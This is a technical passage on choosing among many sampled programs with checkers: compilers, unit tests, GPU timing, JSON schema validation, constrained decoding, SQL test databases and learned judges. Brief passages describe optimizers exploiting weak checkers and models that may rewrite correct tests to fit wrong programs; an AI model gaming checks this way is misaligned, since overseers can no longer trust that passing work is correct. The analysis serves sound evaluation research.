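A compiler translates a program into a form the computer can run and rejects programs that break the language's rules. In many languages, it also checks types, for instance that a function expecting a number doesn't receive text. Lean uses type checking too, but a Lean type can state an entire theorem, while an ordinary function's type usually describes only the kind of data it takes and returns.

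The following TypeScript function should return the middle value of a list with an odd number of entries:

```typescript
function middle(values: number[]): number {
  values.sort();
  return values[Math.floor(values.length / 2)];
}
```

It compiles, because it takes a list of numbers and returns a number. But `sort()` compares entries as text by default, so it puts 10 before 2. For the list 2, 9, 10, the function returns 2 instead of 9.

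The success formula shows how little compilation helps with selection. Every correct program compiles, so t is 100%, and the precision ceiling is the success rate divided by the share of programs that compile. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) cites a data set of translated code in which 44.3% of GPT-4's programs had compilation errors. If the model solves a task 1% of the time and 55.7% of its programs compile, the ceiling is 1.8%. Five samples already give 1.76%, so drawing hundreds more adds almost nothing. Compilation helps even less as models make fewer compilation errors. The same paper cites an error rate of about 25% for OpenAI's o1 models translating C to Rust, which would give a ceiling of 1.3%.

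Type-constrained generation applies the type rules as the model writes. After each token, a checker works out which continuations could still lead to a well-typed program and blocks the others. This avoids wasting samples on programs with type errors, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities. It also doesn't remove every compilation error. The constraints sometimes push the model into a loop, and it reaches the token or time limit before finishing the program. Completed programs can still contain mistakes like the one in `middle`.

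### Choosing the fastest program

When the task is to make a program faster, the score is usually its measured running time. Much of this work concerns GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors and are unrelated to Lean's kernel. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026) describes a common measure, the share of generated programs that are correct and exceed a chosen speedup over a reference program.

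Timing noise makes the winner of a large batch look faster than it is. Suppose 100 programs all take exactly 10 milliseconds, and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2%. The smallest of the 100 measurements is on average 2.5 standard deviations below the true value, so the winner appears to take 9.5 milliseconds, an error of 5%. With 1,000 programs, the average error would be 6.5%.

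Noise also produces false acceptances. If a check accepts any program that measures faster than an accurately timed reference, a program of equal speed passes half the time. With ten such programs, at least one passes 99.9% of the time. Requiring a margin of four standard deviations lowers the false-acceptance rate to about 0.003% per program, so a batch of 300 would produce a false speedup about 1% of the time.

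Averaging a hundred independent timings per program would cut the standard deviation of the noise from 2% to 0.2%, and the illusory gain from picking the fastest of 100 equal programs from 5% to 0.5%. It is often quicker to time every program briefly, pick the fastest and measure it again. The second measurement's error is independent of the selection, so on average it gives the true speed. Reporting this result alone, without averaging in the first, keeps the selection bias out. If the second round is used to choose among several finalists, the winner needs a third measurement.

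If the programs differ in speed, picking the one with the fastest measured time still helps. Timing errors reduce the gain but don't make the choice worse as N grows. Independent, normally distributed noise in a reward model's scores has the same effect.

Repeated timing works only if the errors are independent. Processors change speed as they warm up or sit idle, and data left in fast memory can make later runs look quicker. *Xe-Forge* (2026) therefore runs each program 200 times before timing it, then clears the fast memory before each of 100 timed runs. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), a custom timing loop let the processor idle and slow down between runs, so the researchers mistakenly withdrew a real speedup. They recommend using the benchmark's own timing function, and they rechecked every claimed speedup in a separate process.

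A slow reference can distort a measured speedup more than timing noise does. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) compared generated GPU kernels with the standard library PyTorch, but let PyTorch use TF32, a faster, lower-precision number format, and added hidden correctness tests. With these changes, GPT-5.5's overall speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower overall than PyTorch's. The hidden tests caught only a small number of kernels, so most of the drop probably came from the faster reference. Repeating the timings against the original reference would not have revealed the problem.

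### Evolutionary program search

Evolutionary search, the approach behind Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, repeats selection over many rounds. In each round, a language model modifies promising programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. Later samples can build on earlier progress, but also on a lucky measurement. If 10,000 programs were equally fast and each timing had a 2% error, the best recorded time would be almost 8% too low. Measuring the surviving programs again before each round would keep the search from choosing programs because of lucky timings.

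Some systems also make the evaluator more precise. *The FM Agent* (2025), which evolves GPU kernels, increased the number of timed runs from 10 to 128, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.6 if the errors are independent. It also tightened the permitted numerical error from 0.01 to 0.0001 to limit how much speed a program could gain by computing less accurately. *KernelFoundry* (2026) sets the number of runs according to how long a program takes and requires at least one second of timed work.

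A deterministic evaluator can still make the same error every time. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* combines evolutionary search with guarantees that Lean checks. A review of its calculations found that rounding could make a bound one step too low, giving 10,000 where exact arithmetic gives 10,001. Repeating the calculation would have returned the same wrong number, so the system now confirms every such bound with exact arithmetic.

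## Unit tests as the selector for code

Unit tests can reject many of the wrong programs that a compiler accepts. A deployed system doesn't have a benchmark's hidden tests, so its false-acceptance rate f depends largely on where its own tests come from.

### Where the tests come from

Some task descriptions contain examples. Programming contests usually give one or two, and the expected outputs are almost always right because the problem setters supply them. According to Li and colleagues, a CodeContests test problem has 1.7 examples on average and about 200 tests for grading. Examples catch programs that misread the task or print the answer in the wrong format. They often miss rare cases, and small inputs don't reveal that a program is too slow for large ones.

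Most software projects already have regression tests, which check that a change hasn't broken anything that used to work. These tests can't show that a patch fixes a newly reported bug, because the buggy code normally passes them too.

A language model can write tests for the task at hand, including tests of unusual cases, but working out the expected output can be as hard as the task itself. *CVeDRL* (Shi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) ran generated tests on correct programs to measure how often the expected output was wrong. For tests written by GPT-4o, the rate was 17% on HumanEval+, 25% on a set of LeetCode problems and 30% on MBPP+.

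A test's expected output can come from writing a program and running it, but that program may contain the bug the test should catch. *DuET* (2026) therefore also has a language model work out the output from pseudocode, and settles disagreements by a weighted vote.

### AlphaCode: a million programs and ten submissions

In 2022, AlphaCode showed how far a few reliable examples can go with a very large N. It works in four steps:

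1. A model writes up to a million programs for a contest problem, half in Python and half in C++. Random topic tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt make the programs more varied.
2. The system runs every program on the problem's examples and discards those that fail.
3. A second model writes more inputs, without expected outputs. The system runs the remaining programs on these inputs and groups programs that give identical results.
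4. The system submits one program from each group, starting with the largest, up to a total of ten.

The third step works even if some inputs are invalid, because it only compares programs with each other. Larger groups are more likely to be correct, since correct programs all behave alike while wrong ones can differ in many ways.

On average, 0.73% of the largest model's programs passed the examples. Correct programs should pass them too, so the average false-acceptance rate was at most 0.73%. At a 0.73% pass rate, a million samples still leave about 7,300 programs, far more than the system can submit.

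With grouping, the 41-billion-parameter model solved 21.0% of validation problems from 1,000 samples each, 31.8% from 100,000 and 34.2% from a million. Without grouping, it needed a million samples to reach 31.8%, ten times as many. When Li and colleagues submitted programs at random instead of using the examples to select them, drawing more samples did not improve the results.

AlphaCode has an advantage over ordinary best-of-N because only one of its ten submissions has to be correct. Li and colleagues also report single-submission results for Codex on APPS, another set of programming problems. On the introductory problems, a single sample was correct 4.1% of the time. Using the examples to choose among 1,000 programs raised this to 22.8%, close to the coverage of 25.0%, the share of problems for which at least one program was correct. These figures are probably too high because the hidden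 tests in APPS accept many wrong programs.

### CodeT: combining generated tests with agreement

Many tasks come without examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, had one model write both the programs and the tests. CodeT runs every program on every test and groups programs that pass exactly the same tests. It then submits a program from the group with the highest score:

score = number of programs in the group × number of tests they pass

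Suppose a program must decide whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except that years divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400. Three of the model's five programs apply the full rule, and two check only whether the year is divisible by 4. The model also writes four tests, but the last one incorrectly treats 1900 as a leap year.

| Test | Full rule (3 programs) | Divisible by 4 (2 programs) |
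|---|---|---|
| 2024 is a leap year | pass | pass |
| 2023 is not a leap year | pass | pass |
| 2000 is a leap year | pass | pass |
| 1900 is a leap year (wrong) | fail | pass |
| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 × 4 = 8 |

CodeT chooses a correct program here, although the wrong programs pass more tests. But if two programs had applied the full rule and three had not, the wrong group would have won by 12 to 6. With the last test corrected, the wrong group would still have won by 9 to 8.

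Drawing more samples doesn't solve CodeT's problem with rare correct programs because, as in majority voting, the proportions of correct and incorrect programs stay about the same. If 1% of programs are correct and 20% share the same mistake, the correct group wins only if it passes more than 20 times as many tests as the incorrect group. CodeT therefore works poorly on the hard tasks for which hundreds of samples would be useful.

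On HumanEval, CodeT raised a Codex model's accuracy from 47.0% to 65.8% with 100 programs per problem, though at least one program was correct for 92.1% of the problems. On the much harder CodeContests problems, it raised accuracy from 0.7% to only 2.1% with 1,000 programs per problem, though at least one was correct for 13.9%.

With a weaker Codex model, CodeT chose a wrong group on 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems even though the model had written a correct program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues attributed about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missing corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem. One ambiguous description asked for the sum of the first and last values in a list, but the programs CodeT chose added up all the values.

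### How many tests to generate

The first few generated tests help the most. With ten tests per problem, CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 56.5%, about half of its total improvement. Accuracy reached 65.5% with at most 150 tests and 65.8% with at most 500. Generating hundreds of tests can also take a lot of compute. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) ran CodeT with up to 500 tests on HumanEval+, but limited it to 100 on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems with longer descriptions and solutions.

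In *Dynamic Scaling of Unit Tests for Code Reward Modeling*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested larger batches. For each HumanEval+ problem, they drew 200 programs and 100 generated tests, each with several cases, and submitted the program that passed the most tests. When GPT-4o wrote the tests, going from one test to 100 raised accuracy by about 11 points for programs by Llama3-8B and 5 for programs by Llama3-70B. The gains were larger on harder problems. In one combination of models, however, accuracy fell as they used more computation. They suspect that larger batches contained more wrong programs that happened to satisfy the tests.

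They also trained an 8-billion-parameter test writer, CodeRM-8B. Its tests raised the accuracy of Llama3-8B on HumanEval+ from 53.6% to 72.0%, and that of GPT-4o-mini from 83.0% to 86.4%. On LiveCodeBench, Llama3-8B improved from 12.0% to 15.2% and GPT-4o-mini from 34.8% to 39.2%. Shi and colleagues' test writer, CVeDRL, achieves similar results with only 0.6 billion parameters. Increasing the number of its tests from about ten to 100 brought little further improvement.

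In theory, many independent tests could handle a very large batch. Shi and colleagues derive a condition for choosing a correct program with probability g when N programs each face M tests. If each program is correct with probability p, the share of tests with correct expected outputs must be at least

(1 + √((2/M) · ln(N · (1 − p)/(1 − g)))) / (1 + c)

where c is the average branch coverage, the share of a program's alternative paths that the tests run. For 300 programs, a 1% success rate, a 90% target and a c of 95%, at least 72% of the expected outputs must be correct if there are 100 tests. With 3,000 programs the requirement rises only to 75%, because N appears inside a logarithm. With just ten tests and 300 programs, the formula asks for more than 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

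The formula treats the tests as independent, so each new test gives a wrong program another chance to fail. But tests written by the same model tend to share its misunderstandings, which limits how much additional tests can help. Ma and colleagues found that a single CodeRM-8B test on HumanEval+ accepted 61% of correct programs and 11% of wrong ones. Combining 100 tests raised these rates to 77% and 16%. A checker with these rates would have a precision ceiling of 82% on a task the model solves half the time, but only 4.5% on one it solves once in a hundred tries. Picking the program that passes the most tests is stricter than accepting every program above a fixed mark, so it can exceed these ceilings.

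### When the model writes wrong tests

A wrong test is often harmless. If no program produces the expected output, every program fails the test and the ranking stays the same. Shi and colleagues counted wrong expected outputs in 65% of CodeRM-8B's tests on HumanEval+, compared with 13% of CVeDRL's. Yet both models' tests raised Llama3-8B's accuracy to about 72%. Part of the difference in error rates probably comes from test length, since a CodeRM-8B test makes about seven checks and a CVeDRL test makes two or three.

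The harmful tests, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues call "toxic", are those that correct programs fail and some generated programs pass. The wrong test for 1900 is an example, because programs that ignore the exception for century years pass it. Toxic tests are a particular risk when one model writes both the programs and the tests, since the same misreading of the task can produce a wrong program and a test that it passes.

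The tests can come from a stronger model than the one that writes the programs. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues replaced InCoder-6B's tests with tests from their best Codex model, CodeT's accuracy on MBPP rose from 34.4% to 50.3%, although InCoder-6B still wrote the programs in the same way.

Other methods try to remove or repair wrong tests. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies CodeT's agreement rule to the tests and discards those that don't fit the consensus among the generated programs. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), when a test fails, the model can change either the program or the test. This keeps a wrong test from forcing a change to a correct program, but the model may also rewrite a correct test to fit a wrong program. Neither method has an outside source of correct outputs, so either method can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently.

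### Choosing patches for real repositories

For a bug report in an existing project, a system can combine regression tests with a test that reproduces the bug. The reproduction test should fail on the original code and pass after the fix. If it passes on the original code, it doesn't detect the bug. A test that meets both conditions may still check the wrong behavior. For instance, if a function crashes on an empty list, a test that only checks that the function doesn't crash would also accept a patch that returns a wrong value.

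*CodeMonkeys* (Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues, 2025) relied on reproduction tests for the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made ten attempts at each issue, writing a patch and a test script each time and revising both after running them. The system then ran all ten scripts on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most. The model chose among those three, writing new tests to tell them apart. Having the model choose directly from all ten without running tests worked less well than choosing by the number of tests passed. CodeMonkeys did not use the projects' regression tests.

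In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) keep the patches with the best regression test results and rank them by how many generated tests they pass. Separately, a learned judge reads each patch and the agent's record of its work, then estimates whether the patch is correct. Accuracy leveled off at 42% to 43% with either method alone and rose to 51.0% with both. Jain and colleagues explain that the tests often couldn't distinguish between patches, and that the agent's commentary could mislead the judge.

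The table compares these systems on SWE-bench Verified. The third row shows another experiment by Ehrlich and colleagues, who used CodeMonkeys' selection method to choose among the final patches from five systems.

| Source of patches | Patches per issue | One patch | Selected patch | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMonkeys | 10 | 45.8% | 57.4% | 69.8% |
| R2E-Gym | 26 | 34.4% | 51.0% | 64.4% |
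| Five systems | 5 | 60.9% | 66.2% | 80.8% |

In the first two rows, selection achieved about half of the possible improvement over a single patch. With the five systems, it achieved only about a quarter, so their 80.8% coverage helped little. R2E-Gym's accuracy was 49.4% with 16 patches, and ten more raised it by 1.6 points.

Few repository experiments have used hundreds of patches. Jain and colleagues list SWE-RL, a 70-billion-parameter model, as resolving 41.0% of the issues when tests chose among 500 patches per issue. R2E-Gym's smaller model resolved a larger share with 16. A large batch therefore doesn't guarantee a high score, but the systems differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of N.

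More computation can also go into the tests. Jain and colleagues found that running the test-writing agent more times improved selection and could be more efficient than only producing more patches. *TEX* (2026) also scales up test-writing agents and runs their work to cross-check it.

### The cost of running tests

Running every test on every program quickly takes a lot of compute. The experiment by Ma and colleagues uses 200 programs and 100 tests per problem, which requires 20,000 test runs for each problem. Repository tests can take much longer per run because the system may have to start a container and install the project's dependencies.

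*Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between speed and accuracy on short Python programs. Its staged method first discards programs that fail a few tests, then uses a reward model to rank the rest. On average, it processed 11.64 times as many programs per second as the full test suite, but its accuracy was 8.26% lower in relative terms, which would turn 50% into about 46%.

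On CodeContests, with programs from a 7-billion-parameter model, the full test suite processed about three programs per second on a 64-core machine. A staged method, which ran ten tests and then applied the larger of two reward models, processed 66 per second. The full suite would therefore take 102 seconds to process 300 programs, and the staged method under five. The staged method's accuracy in choosing one program out of 64 was 18.1%, compared with 20.7% for the full suite. The full suite also defined which programs counted as correct, so it never accepted a wrong one. A deployed system's own tests could accept wrong programs.

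The reward model contributed little to the staged method's accuracy. On CodeContests, picking the most common program left after ten tests was nearly twice as fast as using the reward model and almost as accurate (17.1% versus 18.1%). On HumanEval, it was more accurate (92.5% versus 90.1%). Most of the benefit came from the ten tests, and it made little difference which tests Orlanski and colleagues chose.

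A system that has the full suite can save time by running ten tests on every program and the rest of the suite only on those that pass. It accepts the same programs, because a program that fails one of the ten would fail the full suite anyway. On CodeContests, ten tests removed 90% to 97% of programs, which would leave 9 to 30 out of 300. Orlanski and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it for future work.

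Whether testing is the main expense also depends on the cost of generating each sample. At the cloud prices Orlanski and colleagues used, running the full suite cost $28 per 100,000 programs, or about 8 cents for 300. Model inference for CodeMonkeys cost about $4.60 per issue for only ten patches, not counting machine time for running tests. Writing the patches and tests accounted for 79% of the $4.60, and selection for 6%. Testing short programs can therefore be slow but inexpensive, while generating hundreds of patches with a repository agent can be unaffordable even before testing.

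### Judges that do not run the code

A learned judge can score a program by reading it, without an environment to run it in. In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) trained such judges to find the one correct program among two to five candidates. Guessing would succeed about 32% of the time. Their best 14-billion-parameter judge was right 88.0% of the time when each wrong program passed at most half of its tests. When the wrong programs passed 70% to 90% of their tests, its accuracy dropped to 66.8%.

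That drop matters for large batches because a test filter removes the obviously bad programs and leaves the near misses for the judge. Orlanski and colleagues found that their reward models often gave high scores to programs with small mistakes, such as using `/` instead of `//` for whole-number division in Python, or removing items from a list while looping over it. A single test can be enough to catch such a mistake, even when the program is only one character away from correct.

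Other judges predict what a test run would show. *SWE-World* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write a test report for a patch without running anything. Using this judge to choose among eight patches per issue raised the share of resolved issues on SWE-bench Verified from 55.0% to 68.2%. On the same patches, R2E-Gym's judge reached 59.4% and leveled off at about five patches per issue. A judge from the OpenHands project reached 59.6%, but its results fluctuated from three patches onward.

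This is a strong result for so few samples, but it may depend on information that a deployed system lacks. *SWE-Master* (2026), which uses the same kind of simulated test run, lists test cases among the judge's inputs. If these are the benchmark's hidden tests, the judge's input includes the tests used for grading. The experiment used at most eight patches per issue, and *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), which compares several kinds of judge, uses at most 16.

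Judging long agent sessions also takes a lot of compute, since the judge may have to read the whole session. *LatentSift* (2026) reduces this compute by scoring a patch from the internal states that the agent's model computed while writing it, so no second model has to read the session.

A judge's overall accuracy can also overstate how well it selects. Iyengar found that a patch judge for SWE-bench Verified gave higher scores on issues that the agent solved more often. Across all issues, a random correct patch outscored a random wrong one 79% of the time, but when both patches were for the same issue, it did so only 75% of the time. Part of the judge's overall accuracy came from recognizing easy issues, which doesn't help it choose between patches for the same issue.

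## Schema checks and other checks on structured output

Other programs often read a model's output directly, so it has to follow a fixed format. The most common one is JSON, which stores named values and lists as text. A tool call, for example, is usually a JSON object with the arguments for a function, such as one that books a meeting. A program can check the format quickly, but output in the right format can still contain the wrong values.

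### What a schema validator tests

JSON Schema is a language for describing which JSON documents are acceptable, and a validator is a checker that compares a document with such a description. This schema is for a tool that books meetings:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "attendee": {"type": "string"},
    "date": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{4}-[0-9]{2}-[0-9]{2}$"},
    "start": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^[0-9]{2}:[0-9]{2}$"},
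    "minutes": {"enum": [15, 30, 60]}
  },
  "required": ["attendee", "date", "start", "minutes"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The schema requires all four keys and forbids any others. The attendee must be text, the date and start time must be text in a set pattern, and the length must be 15, 30 or 60. A validator would reject a call without a date, a length of 45 minutes, or the text `"30"` in place of the number 30.

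Suppose a user asks for half an hour with Priya at 3 p.m. on December 8, 2026, and the model writes this call:

```json
{"attendee": "Priya", "date": "2026-12-08", "start": "03:00", "minutes": 30}
```

A function call can be valid under its schema and still book a meeting for 3 a.m. A stricter schema could exclude the night hours, but the right time depends on the request, so a fixed schema can't check whether the meeting should be at 3 p.m. or 4 p.m.

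Getting a valid output rarely takes hundreds of samples. If 90% of outputs are valid, three samples have a 99.9% chance of including at least one valid output, and if 50% are valid, ten samples give the same chance. As with compilation, the check does little to find a correct answer. If the model makes the right call 1% of the time and 90% of its calls are valid, at most 1.1% of the calls that pass the check are correct.

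The 99.9% figure assumes that every sample has the same 90% chance of being valid, but some format errors recur each time. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Depending on the model, 79% to 100% of outputs were valid, and the failures persisted across repeated samples at several temperatures. Resampling does little to fix such errors, but constrained decoding can prevent them.

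### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding enforces the format while the model writes, much as type-constrained generation enforces a programming language's type rules:

1. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for what may follow what.
2. Before each token, it works out which tokens could still lead to a valid document.
3. The model computes its probabilities as usual, and the software sets those of all other tokens to zero. This step is known as masking.
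4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and draws a token.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the document is complete.

For example, after `"minutes":` a model might assign 50% probability to a quotation mark, 40% to `30` and 10% to `60`. The schema doesn't allow text here, so the mask removes the quotation mark, and the other two probabilities become 80% and 20%.

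If the software enforces the whole schema, every finished output is valid, so a separate schema check is redundant. It would accept all answers, right or wrong, so both t and f would be 100% and precision would equal the model's success rate.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues prove in *Constrained Decoding* (2026) that masking cannot make a correct answer less likely if the grammar allows that answer and the prompt and preceding reasoning stay the same. Masking divides each allowed token's probability by the total for all allowed tokens, which is at most 1, so the probability cannot fall.

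Masking tokens that would break the format can also make wrong answers more likely. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is about to write 89,000 where the format requires 89000. The mask blocks the comma, and the model might continue with another zero and produce 890000. This wrong number would pass a validator that would have rejected 89,000.

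### Support for schema features

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software and tested six constrained decoding systems. The table shows the share of schemas for which each system produced valid output. The "easy" GitHub schemas have 10 to 30 fields, the "medium" ones 30 to 100 and the "hard" ones 100 to 500. OpenAI's system ran on the company's own model and the others ran on a small Llama model, so its results are not directly comparable with theirs.

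| Schemas | No constraints | Guidance | XGrammar | Outlines | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 93% | 95% | 89% |
| GitHub, easy | 65% | 86% | 79% | 59% | 29% |
| GitHub, medium | 38% | 69% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| GitHub, hard | 13% | 41% | 28% | 3% | 9% |

The low figures have different causes. OpenAI's system rejected most of the GitHub schemas but almost always produced valid output for those it accepted. Outlines often exceeded the 40-second time limit. XGrammar accepted most schemas but did not fully enforce them. In the official JSON Schema test suite, it allowed invalid documents in 38 of 45 feature categories, compared with one for Guidance, so users of such software still need a validator.

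Some systems also blocked valid documents. If the blocked document is the correct answer, no number of samples will help.

These results date from January 2025, and the software may have improved since. In Chavan's 2026 test, both Outlines and XGrammar produced valid output on every task with every model, though its 14 schemas were much simpler than the hard GitHub ones. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average.

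### Effect on answer quality

Geng and colleagues found that constrained decoding slightly improved accuracy on reasoning tasks. With Guidance, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.1% to 83.8%. None of the four systems they compared lowered accuracy on any of the three tasks.

Earlier research had found that structured output made models reason worse. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of that loss to differences in prompts and output formats, especially asking a model to reason inside a JSON field. On one task, which requires joining the last letters of four names, Qwen3-1.7B got 45.4% right when it reasoned inside JSON. When it reasoned freely and a larger model then put the answer into JSON, accuracy was 67.3% without masking and 68.9% with it. Qwen3-8B, however, was more accurate when it reasoned inside JSON.

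Constraints can also rule out answers that have the right format but cannot be correct. In the last-letter task, the answer must have exactly four letters. Nguyen and colleagues found that such constraints improved accuracy by up to 17.4%.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that a rigid schema can still interfere with the reasoning of small models, which may need to write out intermediate steps. It calls the worrying case "wrong answer, valid schema". Nguyen and colleagues' proof doesn't rule this out, because it takes the reasoning as given.

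Chavan's results show which errors constraints can fix. Two models wrote prices as text instead of numbers, and constrained decoding corrected this completely. But when Qwen3-0.6B had to search the web and send an email, it only made the search call. Constraints didn't change this, because the schema allowed a list with a single call. Llama-3.2-1B made both calls under XGrammar, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The model still got full marks because the scoring program only checked that the required arguments were present.

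### Comparing argument values

A checker has to look at the values to catch such mistakes. The benchmark in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* does this by parsing each call into a syntax tree, which separates the function name from the arguments, and then comparing the call with a reference. According to *Notation Matters* (2026), this avoids the cost and inconsistency of a language-model judge.

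A deployed system has no reference call, but it can often check some of the values in a call. Before canceling an order, for instance, the system can look up whether the order exists and belongs to the customer. This catches an invented order number but not a mix-up between two of the customer's real orders, so f may be low on one task and high on another.

### Checking the final state

Different sequences of calls can achieve the same result, so a checker that expects one particular sequence may reject correct work. A checker can instead let the model finish and inspect what changed. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated customer service, where an agent talks to a customer and uses tools to change a database. A run passes only if the final database is identical to a goal state and the agent's messages contain any information the task requires (*Lost in Simulation*,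 2026).

This check is strict about database changes but weak on tasks where nothing should change. Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that only returned empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

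Searching the messages for a required phrase can accept wrong answers. "Not refundable" contains "refundable", and an agent can pass by listing every possible answer. Zhu and colleagues recommend guarding against both problems, accepting every correct final state, and checking that unrelated data stayed the same.

With best-of-N, every attempt needs its own copy of the database, since an agent cannot book a flight 300 times to find the best attempt. Somebody also has to define the goal state, which can be easy for a change of address but hard for finding the best available flight.

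### Checking database queries

Language models also translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Two queries can look different and be equivalent, so benchmarks usually run the model's query and a reference query on a test database and compare the results. A wrong query can match by luck. Suppose the question is who is at least 34 years old:

| Database | Correct query (`age >= 34`) | Wrong query (`age > 34`) |
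|---|---|---|
| Ana 29, Ben 41 | Ben | Ben |
| Ana 29, Ben 41, Cleo 34 | Ben, Cleo | Ben |

Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, developed a way to automatically find databases that reveal mistakes in SQL queries. They made an average of 94 altered versions of each reference query, each with one change, such as replacing `>=` with `>`. They then generated 1,000 random databases for each database layout and kept one only if it exposed an altered query that the earlier ones had missed. This left an average of 42 databases per reference query, which together exposed over 99% of the altered queries. Most of the remaining altered queries were equivalent to the reference.

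Zhong and colleagues applied these databases to queries from 21 systems. On average, 6.5% of a system's queries matched the reference on the original database but failed on the larger set. The rate rose from 3.6% for easy queries to 11.0% for the hardest. The 6.5% is a share of all queries, so f is higher, at about 16% for a system that gets 60% of queries right.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) instead used a solver to search for a small database on which two queries give different results. On the BIRD benchmark, this lowered the measured accuracy of the top system tested from 71.3% to 57.8%. But in a sample of 50 disagreements, the system's query was wrong in only 26% of cases. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was wrong in the other 64%. If the sample is representative, about 5% of the queries that passed the original test were wrong, not the 19%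 that the drop in accuracy suggests.

One faulty reference query, for a question about patients with an abnormal test result, contained the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. The database treats the second half as false, so the query failed to exclude results marked `+-`. When the reference is wrong, testing on more databases does harm, because a correct query becomes less likely to match the reference by luck.

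A user's new question usually has no reference query. *GradeSQL* (Tritto, Farano and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to choose a query without one, using a 7-billion-parameter model on BIRD. The first picks at random from the queries that run and return at least one row. The second runs all the queries and picks one that gives the most common result. The third uses a reward model.

| Samples | Runs and returns rows | Most common result | Reward model | Coverage |
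|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 8 | 65.7% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 76.1% |
| 32 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 68.9% | 80.6% |

From 8 to 32 samples, coverage rose by 4.5 points, but no selection method gained more than 0.4 points. The coverage figures may be too high, because they count any query whose result matched on a single database, and a larger batch has more chances to match by luck.

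The first method also fails when the correct answer is an empty list. If even one wrong query returns a row, the method ranks it above every correct query. *ReToolSQL* (2026) picks the most common result among 16 queries but also discards empty results, so it has the same weakness.

Large batches make more sense when a reference exists. If the task is to speed up a slow query, for example, the old query supplies the expected result on any number of generated databases.

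### Testing the checkers themselves

The value checks described above can also have bugs. Ray tested checkers by fuzzing, which means running them on many generated inputs to find ones they handle wrongly. Ray altered answers to simple math, tool-use and coding tasks and counted how many wrong answers each checker accepted. The tool-call test used 500 wrong calls per run. Ray started with a checker that only looked for the required keys, then added one check at a time.

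| Check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required keys | 87% |
| Correct tool name | 75% |
| Correct argument values | 37% |
| No extra keys | 25% |
| No duplicate keys | 12% |
| No text around the JSON object | 0% |

The largest drop came from checking argument values, which requires knowing the correct ones. Checking for duplicate keys matters because two programs may read different dates from an object that contains `date` twice.

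These percentages depend on which errors Ray chose to create. Ray lists eight kinds of alteration, and most steps removed about 62 cases, an eighth of the total. The table therefore seems mainly to show how many kinds of error each check catches. A model's own mistakes could be distributed very differently.

The mathematics checker at first accepted 83% of wrong answers because it took the first number in the text as the answer. Requiring a clearly marked final answer cut this to 23%, and a tighter numerical tolerance cut it to zero. The code checker accepted 55% of wrong programs when it passed any program that printed the expected text. Requiring the function to return the right value lowered this to 26%, and hidden tests lowered it to zero.

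Simple search procedures quickly exploited the weak checkers. When one procedure optimized tool calls to pass the faulty checker, every call in the final round passed, but only 15% satisfied the strict checker. That share was 79% when the procedure optimized for the strict checker instead. In a separate test, two attempts were enough to get a wrong tool call accepted in 98 of 100 trials. Two random draws would succeed about as often with an f of 87%, so random sampling was enough to find the flaw.

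Ray also tried existing tools. The answer checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong mathematics answers. All ten mentioned the correct value without marking it as the final answer, which is wrong under Ray's rules but might be acceptable to a user. A checker based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, and both accepted all 40 correct answers. The validator jsonschema accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them, so the test provides no evidence about schema validation.

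The strict checkers accepted none of the 500 wrong calls, but this result applies only to Ray's generated cases. The tasks were toy examples, and Ray describes the strict checkers as stand-ins for true correctness. Even if the wrong calls had been a random sample of a model's errors, zero acceptances would show with 95% confidence only that f is below about 0.6%. A 90% ceiling at a success rate of 1/300 requires an f of about 0.037%.

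## How often code that passes its tests is wrong

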